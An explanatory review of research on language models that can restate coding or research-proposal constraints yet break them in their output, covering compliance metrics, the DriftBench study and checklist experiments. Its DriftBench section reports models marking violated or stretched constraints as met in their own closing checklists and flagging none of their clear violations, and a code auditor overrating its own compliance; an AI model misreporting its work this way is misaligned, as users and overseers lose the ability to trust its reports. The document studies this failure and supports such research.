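# Getting language models to obey in code the constraints they can restate

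## What it means to restate a constraint and break it in code

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs from a description in plain language. Requests for code tend to include constraints as well as a description of the task. For example, a company may forbid outside libraries for security reasons, or a team may have long-established naming conventions. A model can violate these constraints while getting the task right. Sometimes it restates a constraint correctly and then writes code that breaks it, which looks odd to people who haven't seen it before.

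In an invented example, a user asks for a Python function that takes a folder and returns the number of lines in each text file there. The user sets five conditions. The function may use only Python's standard library. It must handle file paths with pathlib, a standard module that treats a path as an object rather than a string. It may have at most three branches, which are points where the program can go more than one way, such as a loop or an "if". Names must be in snake_case (lower-case words joined by underscores). Every function needs a docstring, a short description at its top.

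When the user asks the model to repeat the conditions, it lists all five without a mistake. Then it writes this:

```python
import os

def count_lines(folder):
    """Map each .txt file in a folder to its number of lines."""
    line_counts = {}
    for file_name in os.listdir(folder):
        if file_name.endswith(".txt"):
            file_path = os.path.join(folder, file_name)
            with open(file_path) as text_file:
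                line_counts[file_name] = len(text_file.readlines())
    return line_counts
```

The function counts lines correctly and passes its tests. It imports nothing from outside the standard library, has one loop and one "if", uses snake_case names and includes a docstring. But it lists the folder, joins the path and opens the file with Python's older functions instead of pathlib, a few lines after the model wrote "use pathlib for paths" in its own list.

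### Scoring the code

Each of the five conditions is a constraint, meaning a stated requirement on how the code is written or what it may use, beyond producing the right output. Counting lines correctly is the function's task rather than a constraint, and ordinary tests check it.

Researchers need a verifier to decide whether code satisfies a constraint. Often this is a linter, a program that scans source code for breaches of style rules without running it. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) drew up 30 constraints for Python, most of them from the rules of a linter called Ruff. The pathlib, branch and docstring conditions above all closely resemble constraints on their list. Where Ruff had no suitable rule, they wrote their own checks, some of which parse the code into a tree of its grammatical parts and inspect the tree. Every check returns either pass or fail.

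Some constraints are too vague to check with fixed rules. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) uses fixed rules for naming style and docstrings but a second language model to judge readability. A judging model is also a verifier, though a less dependable one, and compliance figures depend a good deal on the verifier. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) scored the same pieces of ordinary writing both ways. With five instructions per piece, 57% of the pieces followed all five according to fixed rules, compared with 82% according to the judging model, GPT-4o.

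There are two ways to combine the verdicts. The per-constraint rate is the share of individual constraints that the code satisfies, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. The all-constraints rate is the share of tasks in which the code satisfies every constraint, which is 0 here because the only task has a miss. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) used both rates to score general writing tasks, under the names instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy. Later work on code has used "soft satisfaction" and "instruction-level score" for the per-constraint rate, and "hard satisfaction" and "task-level score" for the all-constraints rate. The all-constraints standard is still used for coding agents, which are models that edit whole code repositories by themselves. In *ANCHOR* (2026), an agent that misses a single checklist item is not counted as fully compliant on the task.

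Both rates are separate from functional correctness, which is usually measured by pass@1, the share of tasks whose first generated solution passes the functional tests. The line-counting function passes its tests, so pass@1 is 1 while the all-constraints rate is 0. A function can also obey every constraint and return wrong numbers.

It can also happen that constraints themselves make programs fail, since added constraints tend to lower pass@1. Zhong and colleagues express the loss as functional regression, the relative fall in pass@1 after constraints are added to the same tasks:

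functional regression = (S₀ − Sₖ) / S₀

S₀ is pass@1 without constraints and Sₖ is pass@1 with k constraints. If a model solves 50% of the tasks without constraints and 47% with five, the regression is (50 − 47) / 50, or 6%. Because the measure is relative, the same three-point drop is a smaller regression for a model that starts with a higher score. A fall from 80% to 77%, for example, is a regression of just under 4%. A negative value means the model solved more tasks with the constraints than without.

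### How misses compound

A model that rarely breaks any one constraint can still break at least one in many of its programs. Suppose it keeps each of five constraints in 90% of its programs, and that breaking one has no bearing on whether it breaks the others. The chance that a program keeps all five is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so about 41% of the programs break at least one. With ten such constraints, only about 35% of the programs keep them all. To keep all five constraints in 90% of its programs, the model would have to keep each one about 98% of the time.

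The multiplication is only an approximation, and it rests on two assumptions that can fail separately.

Multiplying the rates for individual constraints predicts how often a model will keep them all only if each is as easy to keep alongside the others as alone. Harada and colleagues tested this on 500 short Python problems, to which they attached between one and six style constraints. When they multiplied rates measured with each constraint alone, the prediction for six constraints was off by 31 percentage points on average. When they multiplied rates measured with all six present, the average error was 1 point. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept a limit on line length 99% of the time when it was the only constraint, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept it 97% of the time. With five other constraints in the prompt, those rates fell to 20% and 2%. These models date from 2024 and the figures are a poor guide to today's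 models, but a rate measured on one constraint alone still can't be assumed to hold when others are added.

It also assumes that misses in the same program are independent. If each of five constraints is met 90% of the time, the share of programs that meet all five could be as low as 50%, if no program has more than one miss, or as high as 90%, if every faulty program breaks all five. Independence gives 59%, fairly near the bottom of that range.

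For constraints on ordinary prose, independence seems to be close to the truth. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, compared failures across 36 types of constraint and 15 models. The average correlation between two constraints was 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together. The exceptions were mostly constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. If a response has the wrong number of sentences, everything that counts sentences fails at once. (Vasileva also reports more joint successes than the product predicts when constraints are few. That surplus is largest with a single constraint, where there is no second one to correlate with, so it probably comes from how the baseline rates were averaged.)

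One piece of code can affect several constraints. If the model adds a helper function to the line counter as an afterthought, with a camelCase name and no docstring, that one decision breaks two constraints. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* includes tasks with four constraints that all concern data structures. On these tasks, GPT-4o satisfied 42.4% of the individual constraints. If the misses were independent, it would have satisfied all four in about 3% of the tasks, but it did so in 18.8%. The most likely reason is that the constraints are related, since a program built on the wrong data structure can hardly perform the right operations on it, though some tasks may also be easier than others. Multiplying rates gives a rough estimate for unrelated constraints, but it can't replace counting the programs that satisfy all of them.

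### Restated or not, honored or not

All of these scores describe the code, not whether the model could also have stated the constraint. They therefore can't distinguish a model that breaks a constraint it can state from the more ordinary case of a model that overlooked or misread it. Two yes-or-no questions separate these cases, namely whether the model can state the constraint and whether its code obeys it. The counts below are invented and represent 100 runs of the line-counting task, scored only on the pathlib constraint.

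| | Honored in the code | Broken in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Restated correctly | Restated, honored: the model lists the constraint and the code complies (60 runs) | Restated, broken: the model lists the constraint and the code goes against it (25 runs) |
| Not restated correctly | Not restated, honored: the code complies anyway, by habit or luck (5 runs) | Not restated, broken: the model missed or misread the constraint (10 runs) |

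The 25 runs at the top right are the restate-versus-honor gap, where a model restates a constraint that its own output breaks. Real models do this too. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, a study of research proposals, Kruthof (2026) calls this cell's share of all runs the knows-but-violates rate, which is 25% in the invented example. "Knows" is a generous word, because a correct restatement shows that the model can reproduce the constraint on demand, but not how much the constraint influenced what it wrote.

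A remedy narrows the gap only if it moves runs from "restated, broken" to "restated, honored", and compliance alone doesn't show whether it did. In the table, the code complies in 65 runs. If a clearer prompt led the model to restate and honor the constraint in the ten runs where it had misread it, compliance would rise to 75 runs, but the gap would stay at 25. If a different remedy left those misreadings alone and fixed ten of the "restated, broken" runs, compliance would also rise to 75, but the gap would shrink to 15. Researchers who checked only the code would report the same ten-point gain in both cases and could not tell which remedy they had found.

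The knows-but-violates rate can also be misleading on its own, so all four cells are needed to see what a remedy did. If a remedy gets the model to restate the constraint in those ten misread runs but the code still breaks it, the rate rises from 25% to 35% even though no program got worse.

When a model is asked to restate a constraint, the timing of the question matters. If the answer stays in the conversation while the model writes its code, the question may act as a reminder and change the behavior being measured. Kruthof avoids this by asking the question in a copy of the conversation and never showing the answer to the model that continues the work. That copy still includes the original brief, so the question tests whether the model can read off the constraints correctly and depends little on memory. Kruthof passes a restatement at 80% accuracy but marks the whole output as non-compliant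 if it stretches or violates a single constraint. In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) study agents that operate computers and robots. They ask the question before the agent acts and then check what it did.

Vasileva infers understanding from near misses. If a prompt demands 50 words and the response has 48, the response fails the constraint but scores about 0.96 for coming close. She reads a high score with a low pass rate as a sign that the model understood the constraint but didn't follow it. This method works for word counts, but it would be of little use for many constraints on code, such as a ban on a library, because they leave hardly any room for a near miss.

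The cells on the left may also reflect habit. Models usually write Python names in snake_case, so a model that follows the naming constraint may be doing what it would have done without it. The pathlib constraint is a better test if the model usually uses the older functions. In that case it is a constraint against default, meaning one that forbids or replaces what the model would normally write. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) calls such constraints counter-intuitive. To control for habit, Liu and colleagues give each task three versions of its rule, each requiring different behavior in the same situation, so an agent that always acts the same way can satisfy at most one. They also run the tasks with no rule to see how often an agent gets it right by chance.

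### Where the four remedies act

Researchers have tried four main remedies, each at a different stage. Before coding, an explicit checklist in the prompt lists the constraints one by one, since they might otherwise be scattered through a paragraph. During planning, the model breaks the requirements into smaller pieces and works out what each one means for the program before writing any code. After a draft, a repair loop runs a verifier on the code, returns the violations it detects and has the model rewrite the program. Each such cycle is called a repair round. In training, developers change the model itself, either by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts paired with compliant answers, or by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the model's own output supplies the reward.

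## Studies that ask for the constraint and then check the output

The best evidence on how often models break constraints they can restate comes from research proposals rather than code. For the DriftBench benchmark, Kruthof gave models a research question with fixed constraints, pushed them to improve their study design over several turns, and checked along the way whether they could still repeat the constraints. A small pilot did the same with programming tasks.

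### How DriftBench works

DriftBench has 38 briefs from 24 fields, including genomics and urban planning. Each brief contains a research question and five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget or a minimum sample size. It also lists three to five "banned moves", which are additions the proposal must not contain. One brief asks for a study of whether vaccine hesitancy in US counties predicts measles outbreaks. The study must leave out counties with fewer than 10,000 residents and must not include a simulation of how the disease spreads.

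Seven models worked on every brief, twice in each of four conditions. In the single-shot condition, the model writes one proposal. In the neutral condition, the conversation has six turns, and the user only says "Continue" between the first and final proposals. In the pressure condition, the user instead spends those middle turns making requests that a real researcher might make, such as making the proposal more novel or adding a component that would make the evidence harder to criticise. The checkpointed condition is the same as the pressure condition, except that the model has to go back over the brief after the second and fourth turns. The experiment produced 2,116 usable runs.

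The model received the same standing instructions in all four conditions: keep track of the hard constraints, refuse any request that would violate one, and end every answer with a constraint checklist.

In the longer conversations, Kruthof ran the restatement probe on a copy of the conversation after each of the first five turns, asking for the objective, the hard constraints and the banned moves word for word. A judging model scored the final proposal's adherence from 0 to 4. A 4 means the proposal fully respects every hard constraint, a 3 means it stretches one or handles it ambiguously, and anything lower means at least one clear violation. For the knows-but-violates rate, the last restatement must reach the 80% pass mark, and any adherence score below 4 counts as non-compliant.

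In one run on the measles brief, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, wrote in its first proposal that it would leave out counties with fewer than 1,000 residents, although the brief set the limit at 10,000. After the fifth turn, it restated all six constraints and all three banned moves correctly, including the figure of 10,000. Its final proposal again gave the limit as 1,000 and marked that constraint as met.

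That run also shows a weakness in the definition. After the second and fourth turns, the model got the limit wrong in its restatement too. It still got eight of the nine items right, and that score of 89% would have counted as knowing the constraints, even though the model was breaking the one it had misstated. This hardly affects the totals, because most restatements were close to perfect. When Claude Opus 4.6 regraded 304 of the final restatements and accepted only exact wording, the number of knows-but-violates runs among them fell from 166 to 165.

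### How often the models broke what they could restate

The last restatement was 97.3% accurate on average. Nearly all of the shortfall came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which hit a limit on answer length. Raising the limit increased its accuracy from 81.2% to 100%, and with that correction every model passed the restatement test in every pressure run. The "not restated" row of the four-cell table is therefore empty, so the knows-but-violates rate is the share of final proposals that the judge scored below 4.

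That share depends heavily on the model and the judge. Kruthof had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 separately score all the pressure runs.

| Model | Knows-but-violates rate, Opus 4.6 judging | Knows-but-violates rate, GPT-5.4 judging | Average share of a brief's constraints not fully met, Opus 4.6 checking one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
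| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

GPT-5.4 has the lowest rate under both judges. Which model is worst depends on the judge, and with GPT-5.4 as the judge, four of the models are too close to rank.

Pressure increased non-compliance, but many proposals were non-compliant without it. In the scores that Kruthof first published, for which GPT-5.4 judged Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus judged the other models, 33.2% of single-shot proposals were non-compliant, compared with 31.3% in the neutral condition and 53.2% under pressure. The increase therefore came from what the user asked for rather than from the length of the conversation. When Opus scored Flash-Lite's proposals turn by turn, the non-compliant share rose from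 42.1% after the first turn to 78.9% after the second, which was the first to contain a pressure request, and was 86.8% by the fifth. GPT-5.4 received the same requests, and its share never went above 21.1%.

### Stretched or violated

Of the two judges, GPT-5.4 gave the same proposals adherence scores averaging 0.535 points lower than Opus did. This gap has a large effect on the compliance rates because 84.5% of the scores under pressure were either 3 or 4, on either side of the cut between non-compliant and compliant. The measured effect of pressure depends much less on the judge. For each model, Kruthof compared the average score under pressure with the single-shot average, and the two judges' figures for the change differed by at most 0.18 points.

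Most of the misses are mild by Opus's scoring, which gave 91.1% of the knows-but-violates runs a 3. The share of proposals with a clear violation rose from 0.6% in the single-shot condition to 4.3% under pressure. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it rose from 3.6% to 26.6%. The judge's instructions also affect the results. When GPT-5.4 was prompted to be skeptical, it found clear violations in 87.0% of the knows-but-violates runs that it rescored.

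The last column of the table shows another inconsistency. Checking the hard constraints one at a time, Opus found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed an average of 6.2% of them. No brief has more than eight, so any proposal with a miss fails at least 12.5% of its constraints, and an average of 6.2% means that at most about half of Sonnet's proposals can contain a miss. Yet Opus marked 75.0% of the same model's proposals as non-compliant when it scored them as a whole. One reason may be that the overall verdict takes in other things. In the measles run, Opus also complained about an analysis that came close to a banned move. (It still gave that run a 3, but called the wrong population limit a clear violation when it checked the constraints singly.)

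Human raters were stricter than the judging model. Four people, one of them Kruthof, rated 110 of the runs without knowing which model or condition they came from. On 486 individual constraints that both the raters and the judge checked, the raters found 61 that the proposal didn't fully meet, and the judge found 26. The raters called 27 of the 61 outright violations, while the judge called none of them violations. Only the judge had seen the closing checklists, so the models' own claims of compliance may have swayed it. By the raters' count, the share of proposals with at least one violation rose from 7.7% in the single-shot condition to 36.6% under pressure. The raters' counts were imprecise too, since on one set of 55 proposals the most lenient rater flagged 31 violations and the strictest flagged 86.

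It seems safe to say that models violate constraints they can restate, and do so more often under pressure. But most of the violations in the headline rates are stretched constraints. It's hard to say what the rates would be for code, where a ban on a library, for example, can hardly be stretched.

### The coding pilot

Kruthof's coding pilot has 10 briefs, four of which are tasks for agents. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.4-mini each worked on every brief twice in the single-shot condition and twice under pressure, and Opus judged all 120 runs. The models again passed the restatement test in every pressure run.

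On code, the knows-but-violates rate under pressure was 80% for Flash-Lite, 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for GPT-5.4-mini. The similarity to the rates for research proposals (76.3%, 25.0% and 15.8%) is misleading. Flash-Lite fell short on code in 19 of its 20 single-shot runs and in 16 of 20 under pressure, so pressure did not widen its gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short in 8 of 20 single-shot runs, but 7 of those 8 answers had hit the length limit. GPT-5.4-mini fell short once in its single-shot runs and twice under pressure. With so few usable runs, the pilot can't show whether pressure matters for either of these two models, and Kruthof does not claim that the finding generalises to code.

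Flash-Lite's result is still interesting because failing on the first attempt resembles the line-counting example more than drifting over a long conversation does. But Opus scored every miss in the pilot as a 3, so if only clear violations counted, the knows-but-violates rate on code would be zero for all three models. The judge had also learned the scale from examples of research proposals, and may have scored programs differently if it had been given coding examples.

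Kruthof executed the programs in a further 16 runs. All 16 passed all of their tests, but Opus marked four as not fully compliant. As with the line counter, the code worked without fully meeting a constraint, though four cases are little evidence.

No study appears to have asked models at scale to restate a constraint and then checked their code against it. The larger studies of coding agents check only the code. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared agents' commits with the instruction files they were given. Average compliance ranged from 51.2% for OpenAI Codex to 66.0% for Copilot. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) varied the wording of an instruction file. Claude Code, running claude-opus-5, complied with direct instructions 78.0% of the time and conditional ones 64.2% of the time. Another agent, running Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed below 1.5% whatever the wording. Asking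 for a restatement would be especially useful there, since the model could have disregarded the file or never taken it in.

The whole coding pilot cost about $20, so cost is not the obstacle. Code is also easier to check than a research proposal. For many constraints, a linter could replace the judging model, which is the largest source of doubt about DriftBench's figures.

### Restating as a remedy

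If models broke constraints because they had forgotten them, making the models restate them partway through should help. The checkpointed condition tests this, although Kruthof presents it as a way to diagnose the problem rather than fix it. Unlike the probe, the checkpoints stay in the conversation, so the model can use them when it continues.

They helped some models and not others. The knows-but-violates rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 76.3% to 72.4% for Flash-Lite. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 25.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the stricter GPT-5.4 as its judge, went from 98.7% to 86.8%. Its improvement looks larger among runs where the length limit didn't cut off the final proposal, from 26 out of 26 to 11 out of 20.

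More specific reminders didn't work much better. In a follow-up with four of the models, Kruthof had GPT-5.4-mini check the proposal after each turn and, if it detected a clear violation, send a warning that named the constraint. Flash-Lite's rate fell from 76.3% to 50.0%, but the rates for Sonnet, Llama and Qwen didn't detectably change.

The models' closing checklists didn't catch their mistakes. Kruthof collected 282 cases from the pressure and checkpointed runs of the five commercial models in which the judge considered a constraint stretched or violated. In 229 of these, the constraint appeared in the model's own closing checklist. The models marked 223 of the 229 as met, 27 of them with some hedging, and gave no verdict on the other six. They didn't flag any of the 4,052 satisfied constraints on their lists either, so a tick carried no information about compliance. Although the models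 were instructed to refuse requests that would violate a constraint, the final answer openly renegotiated the limit in only 2 of the 282 cases.

Some of those ticks may be defensible, because the judge called only 14 of the 282 cases violations and the rest stretches. When Opus reread 50 of the cases without seeing the earlier verdicts, it found that the proposal broke the constraint in 6 and kept it in 19, and it couldn't tell in the other 25. But seven of the 14 violations appeared in a checklist, and the models flagged none of those seven.

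*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, a Tencent experiment on prompt formats, reports a similar but less solid result for code. One model call designed a program, a second wrote it, and a third audited it against the constraints. The audit gave an average compliance of 0.963, while a rule-based scorer gave 0.950. Where the two disagreed, the audit was more lenient 29 times and stricter 11 times. The paper concludes that models overestimate their own compliance. Auditing is a different ability from restating, because the model had to recognise a violation in finished code.

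*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* excludes part of the original evidence for that conclusion. In a first round of tests, DeepSeek appeared to overrate its own code by a wide margin. But all 18 files from that round, which were supposed to solve different tasks, turned out to be byte-for-byte identical. The paper attributes this to a platform fault.

The auditor's leniency may also be an artefact of bugs in the scorer. Fixing them reduced the failures in this experiment from 73 to 47 out of 1,482 checks, which raised the compliance rate from 0.951 to 0.968. The comparison with the auditor gives a rate of 0.950, almost exactly the rate before the fixes. If it used the old scores, which the paper doesn't make clear, the auditor was if anything slightly too strict, and it may have been right in many of the 29 "lenient" disagreements. DriftBench's checklists are better evidence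 that models miss their own violations, even though they concern proposals rather than code.

### Explanations other than forgetting

Forgetting is an unlikely cause in DriftBench, because the models could restate the constraints throughout and the conversations never filled more than 6.3% of a model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Randomness in the models' word choice doesn't seem to be responsible either. Flash-Lite's rate was 82.9% with the randomness turned down, compared with 76.3% before.

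A constraint's influence might still fade as the text grows, even if the model can restate it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes agents that are told to run the tests after every edit and stop doing so in long sessions, although the instruction is still in their context. It recommends inserting short reminders and reports that these work better as user messages than as system messages. These observations come from the experience of people who build such agents, without published figures. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) measured a similar effect for formatting instructions on general questions. Compliance fell most for instructions about the end of a response, by as much as 50% in one model, and a more prominent prompt format recovered 13 to 21% when the context was long.

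Acting on a constraint at the right moment may also be harder than reciting it. *TriggerBench* (2026) tests this by, for example, checking whether a model brings up a security check that someone disabled for debugging. According to *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), the benchmark found a large gap between acting on a standing constraint and retrieving a stated fact, and the gap depends on context length because models act on constraints less reliably as the context grows.

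*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) offers some evidence that coding agents don't lose the instruction. About two thirds of the runs that included the instruction had at least one omission, and the first typically came at around the fourth function. After that first omission, the agents still complied 55.0% of the time. An agent that had lost the instruction entirely would be unlikely to comply so often. This pattern fits an instruction whose influence fades, but fading can't explain much of the DriftBench results, where the largest drop comes at the second turn.

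A better explanation for that drop is that the model has to satisfy both the brief and the latest request, and gives the request too much weight. The neutral condition supports this, since compliance held up when the user only said "Continue." Kruthof doubts that this explains the whole drop, because models given identical requests had very different rates. But the models may just balance the two differently, so the spread isn't strong evidence against the explanation. Flash-Lite's single-shot failures on code are a bigger problem for it, because there was no later request to compete with the brief.

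Those failures would fit better with habit, which *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* gives as the cause of many violations of constraints that go against a model's defaults. In one of its tasks, the prompt banned Python's urllib module. The model wrote its web requests without urllib, but then used one of the module's functions to parse a URL. If habit is the cause, a reminder to avoid urllib may do little, because the model was already trying to. The paper acknowledges that the model may instead have taken the ban to cover only web requests. A word-for-word restatement would not reveal such a misunderstanding, so some apparent cases of knowing a constraint and violating it could be misreadings.

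Sometimes the constraints conflict. In another task from the same experiment, one constraint required CSS Modules, a way of styling web pages that needs a separate file, and another required all output in a single file. A model could restate both perfectly and still have to break one. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) proposes that conflicts of this kind, between rules whose wording doesn't overlap, may be a reason for failures in code generation more broadly. No reminder or repair loop can fix such a case until someone decides which rule takes priority.

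*The Compliance Gap* (2026) attributes the gap between what models agree to do and what they do to training. Developers tune models partly on ratings of the text they produce, and raters who see only the text will reward a promise to follow an instruction whether or not the model keeps it. The paper's experiment asked six models to follow instructions about how to work through a set of 50 files. They agreed at least 90% of the time, and complied in none of 60 sessions under the default prompt. Agreeing to an instruction is not the same as restating it, however, and nothing suggests that the files involved programming. The paper also claims that such ratings make a gap inevitable in any model. That may be true of a gap of some size, but it doesn't explain why, under the same judge, GPT-5.4 fell short in 7.9% of DriftBench's pressure runs and Llama-3.3-70B in 93.4%.

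## Prompt experiments with checklists and structured constraint lists

The argument for a checklist is that a constraint with its own line is harder to overlook, and that the model can compare its code with the list item by item. A checklist also needs no extra software or training.

People use the word for three different procedures. The user can list the constraints in the prompt, the model can write its own list before coding, or the model can tick off the items after coding. A user's list should mainly help with constraints that the model would otherwise miss or misread. A model's own list puts a restatement of the constraints directly before the code, where it may have more influence. Ticking items afterwards helps only if the model notices its misses and fixes them, and the models in DriftBench ticked nearly all the broken constraints on their lists. (Researchers also use checklists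 to score code, as in *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), but those are measuring tools rather than remedies.)

Experiments on checklists have scored only the code, so a gain in compliance doesn't have to mean a narrower restate-versus-honor gap.

### Three ways to write the same six constraints

Tencent's *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* tested whether the format of a user's constraint list matters. It used 12 programming tasks, each with six constraints, two of which went against what models do by default. The prompts gave the constraints as terse tags, short phrases or full sentences, and were otherwise identical. Seven combinations of models designed, wrote and audited the programs in 247 complete runs, and a rule-based verifier checked the code.

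| Encoding | How it expresses one styling constraint | Average length of the six constraints | Per-constraint rate | Rate on ordinary constraints | Rate on constraints against default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | `[Y]CSS_MODULES [!Y]NO_TW` | 122 characters | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.915 |
| Short phrases | CSS Modules only, no Tailwind | 154 characters | 0.963 | 0.993 | 0.895 |
| Full sentences | Use CSS Modules for all styling. Do not use Tailwind | 428 characters | 0.970 | 1.000 | 0.905 |

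The differences are well within chance. For tags against full sentences, the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.6 to +2.1 percentage points, so the data leave room for a small advantage either way but not a large one. (The paper puts the difference itself at 0.3 points in favor of full sentences, while its averages differ by 0.2 points in favor of tags. Both are tiny.)

All three encodings present the constraints as separate items in one block, so the experiment compares lists only with other lists. It doesn't test them against constraints scattered through a paragraph, and therefore doesn't show that checklists are ineffective.

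Scores were also so close to the maximum that a better format had little room to improve them (a ceiling effect). The models missed 1 of 988 checks on the ordinary constraints. The other 46 misses were among the 494 checks on constraints against default. A better format could have made a visible difference there, but the three rates are within 2 points of each other.

The per-constraint rate also makes the results look closer to perfect than they were. The paper doesn't report how many programs satisfied all six constraints, but its counts imply that the 47 misses fell in at least 36 programs, so between 81% and 85% of programs satisfied all six.

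The tags did shorten the constraints by 71% and a typical prompt in the experiment by about a quarter. If the constraints made up only 5% of a long prompt, the tags would shorten it by about 3.5%.

### Passing a checklist from one model to another

A smaller test from the same paper comes closer to having a model write its own checklist. One model call wrote a design document and a second wrote the code from it. The second call received the document with the original constraints, the document alone, or a document that included a checklist. The checklist was either in a structured format or in ordinary language.

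With Claude Opus as the coding model, the per-constraint rate was 0.944 in all four conditions. DeepSeek scored 0.985 with the original constraints and 0.958 with either the document alone or the structured checklist. It was not tested with the ordinary-language checklist.

These samples are very small, with 11 or 12 programs per condition. Opus missed 4 of 72 checks each time, and DeepSeek's apparent drop without the original constraints reflects three misses instead of one. Even the comparison between receiving the original constraints and receiving only the document has a confidence interval of ±6.6 points for Opus. A checklist that prevented half of the misses would have raised the score by less than 3 points, which the experiment could easily have failed to detect.

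The checklist conditions are also confounded, because the researchers had to change the design-stage prompt to get a checklist, and this may have changed the rest of the design. If one change helped and the other hurt, the effects could cancel out. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* acknowledges this and treats the comparison without checklists as its main result, since both of those conditions used the same design document. That comparison suggests that a competent design document can carry the constraints to the coding stage by itself, but it provides little evidence about checklists.

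### Spelling out quality requirements

Pereira (2026), in *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, varied both the format and the level of detail of non-functional requirements (NFRs), which specify how well code does its job rather than what it outputs. The experiment covered performance, error handling, readability and "code smells", which are patterns that tend to make code hard to maintain.

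The baseline prompt stated the requirement in one line, for example "Avoid code smells in the implementation." Two longer prompts added specific constraints and acceptance criteria based on ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality. One was written as a paragraph and the other as JSON, whose labelled fields and separate list items make it the closest of the three to a checklist. GPT-5.4 solved the 164 short Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark under ten rewordings of each prompt.

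Each cell below gives the results for the one-line prompt, the paragraph and the JSON version, in that order. The readability warnings come from Pylint, a linter.

| Requirement in the prompt | Readability warnings per ten lines | Pass@1 (%) | Passed the extended tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.88 / 0.69 / 0.79 | 93.1 / 94.5 / 93.4 | 82.8 / 82.4 / 81.8 |
| Error handling | 0.57 / 0.42 / 0.43 | 95.1 / 92.3 / 93.6 | 81.0 / 76.0 / 78.4 |
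| Code smells | 0.67 / 0.53 / 0.56 | 96.8 / 96.3 / 96.2 | 84.6 / 84.2 / 84.0 |
| Readability | 0.60 / 0.55 / 0.56 | 97.1 / 96.8 / 96.6 | 84.9 / 84.8 / 84.4 |

Readability warnings fell with both longer prompts for all four requirements, and every drop was statistically significant. But the warnings are a proxy for quality and don't measure whether the model did what the prompt asked. The smallest drop, about 8%, came when readability was the requirement. The one-line prompts had probably already achieved most of the possible gain, since code written with no quality requirement had 1.85 warnings per ten lines.

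The longer prompts also made the results more robust to rewording. For the performance requirement, the standard deviation of the readability warnings across the ten rewordings fell from 0.123 to 0.037. Part of this drop may be an artefact, since more similar prompts should produce more similar code. The rewordings of the longer prompts shared a template and resembled each other far more than the one-line versions did.

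Pass@1 didn't improve reliably for any requirement, though baselines of 93% to 97% left little room for improvement. For error handling, the share of programs that passed the extended tests fell with the longer prompts, by 5 points with the paragraph and 2.6 points with JSON, and both drops were significant. This is probably because the model added more code to catch errors and reject bad input, while HumanEval expects exact outputs. A function that raises an error on an unusual input may be following the requirement and still fail the test.

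Pereira found no significant difference in correctness between the paragraph and the JSON version with the same content. As in the Tencent experiment, the format of the constraints had little effect on a strong model.

### Weaker models and longer lists

Weaker models seem to benefit more from structure. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six models build the same small server from a specification in five formats. The specification included six hard rules, such as a ban on direct calls between the server's components. One format was ordinary prose, and the other four set out the rules separately and added material such as diagrams or typed code interfaces. Each model built the server three times from each format.

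An automated check of Claude Sonnet 4.6's code found no violations with prose prompts and two with a numbered list of constraints plus diagrams. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had ten violations with prose prompts, four with the numbered list and diagrams, and between zero and two with each of the other formats. Haiku's drop in violations is the best sign that a list can help when a model has room to improve. But seven of its ten violations with prose came from a single run, and coding agents vary a lot between identical runs. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), 22% of the combinations of vulnerability and setup had mixed outcomes across three repeats.

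The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the numbered list, because the list came with diagrams. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest model, implemented a third of the required web addresses when given prose and no more when given the list and diagrams. It implemented all of them when given typed interfaces, perhaps because it could fill in existing code instead of translating a description. For Sonnet, leaving out the architecture specification made a larger difference than any change of format. A judging model gave Sonnet's code an average of 3 out of 10 for constraint compliance without the specification and 8 with the prose version.

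Real projects often have long lists of rules, many of which are irrelevant to the current task. *TellOnce* (2026) compared giving an agent every rule learned from earlier corrections with giving it only the relevant ones. The shorter list reduced violations in all six settings, by 1.0 to 4.8 points, and changed task scores by at most 0.6 points. On one benchmark, violation rates with the shorter list still ranged from 49.8% to 84.7% depending on the model, and checking and correcting the agent's work reduced them by about another 15 points.

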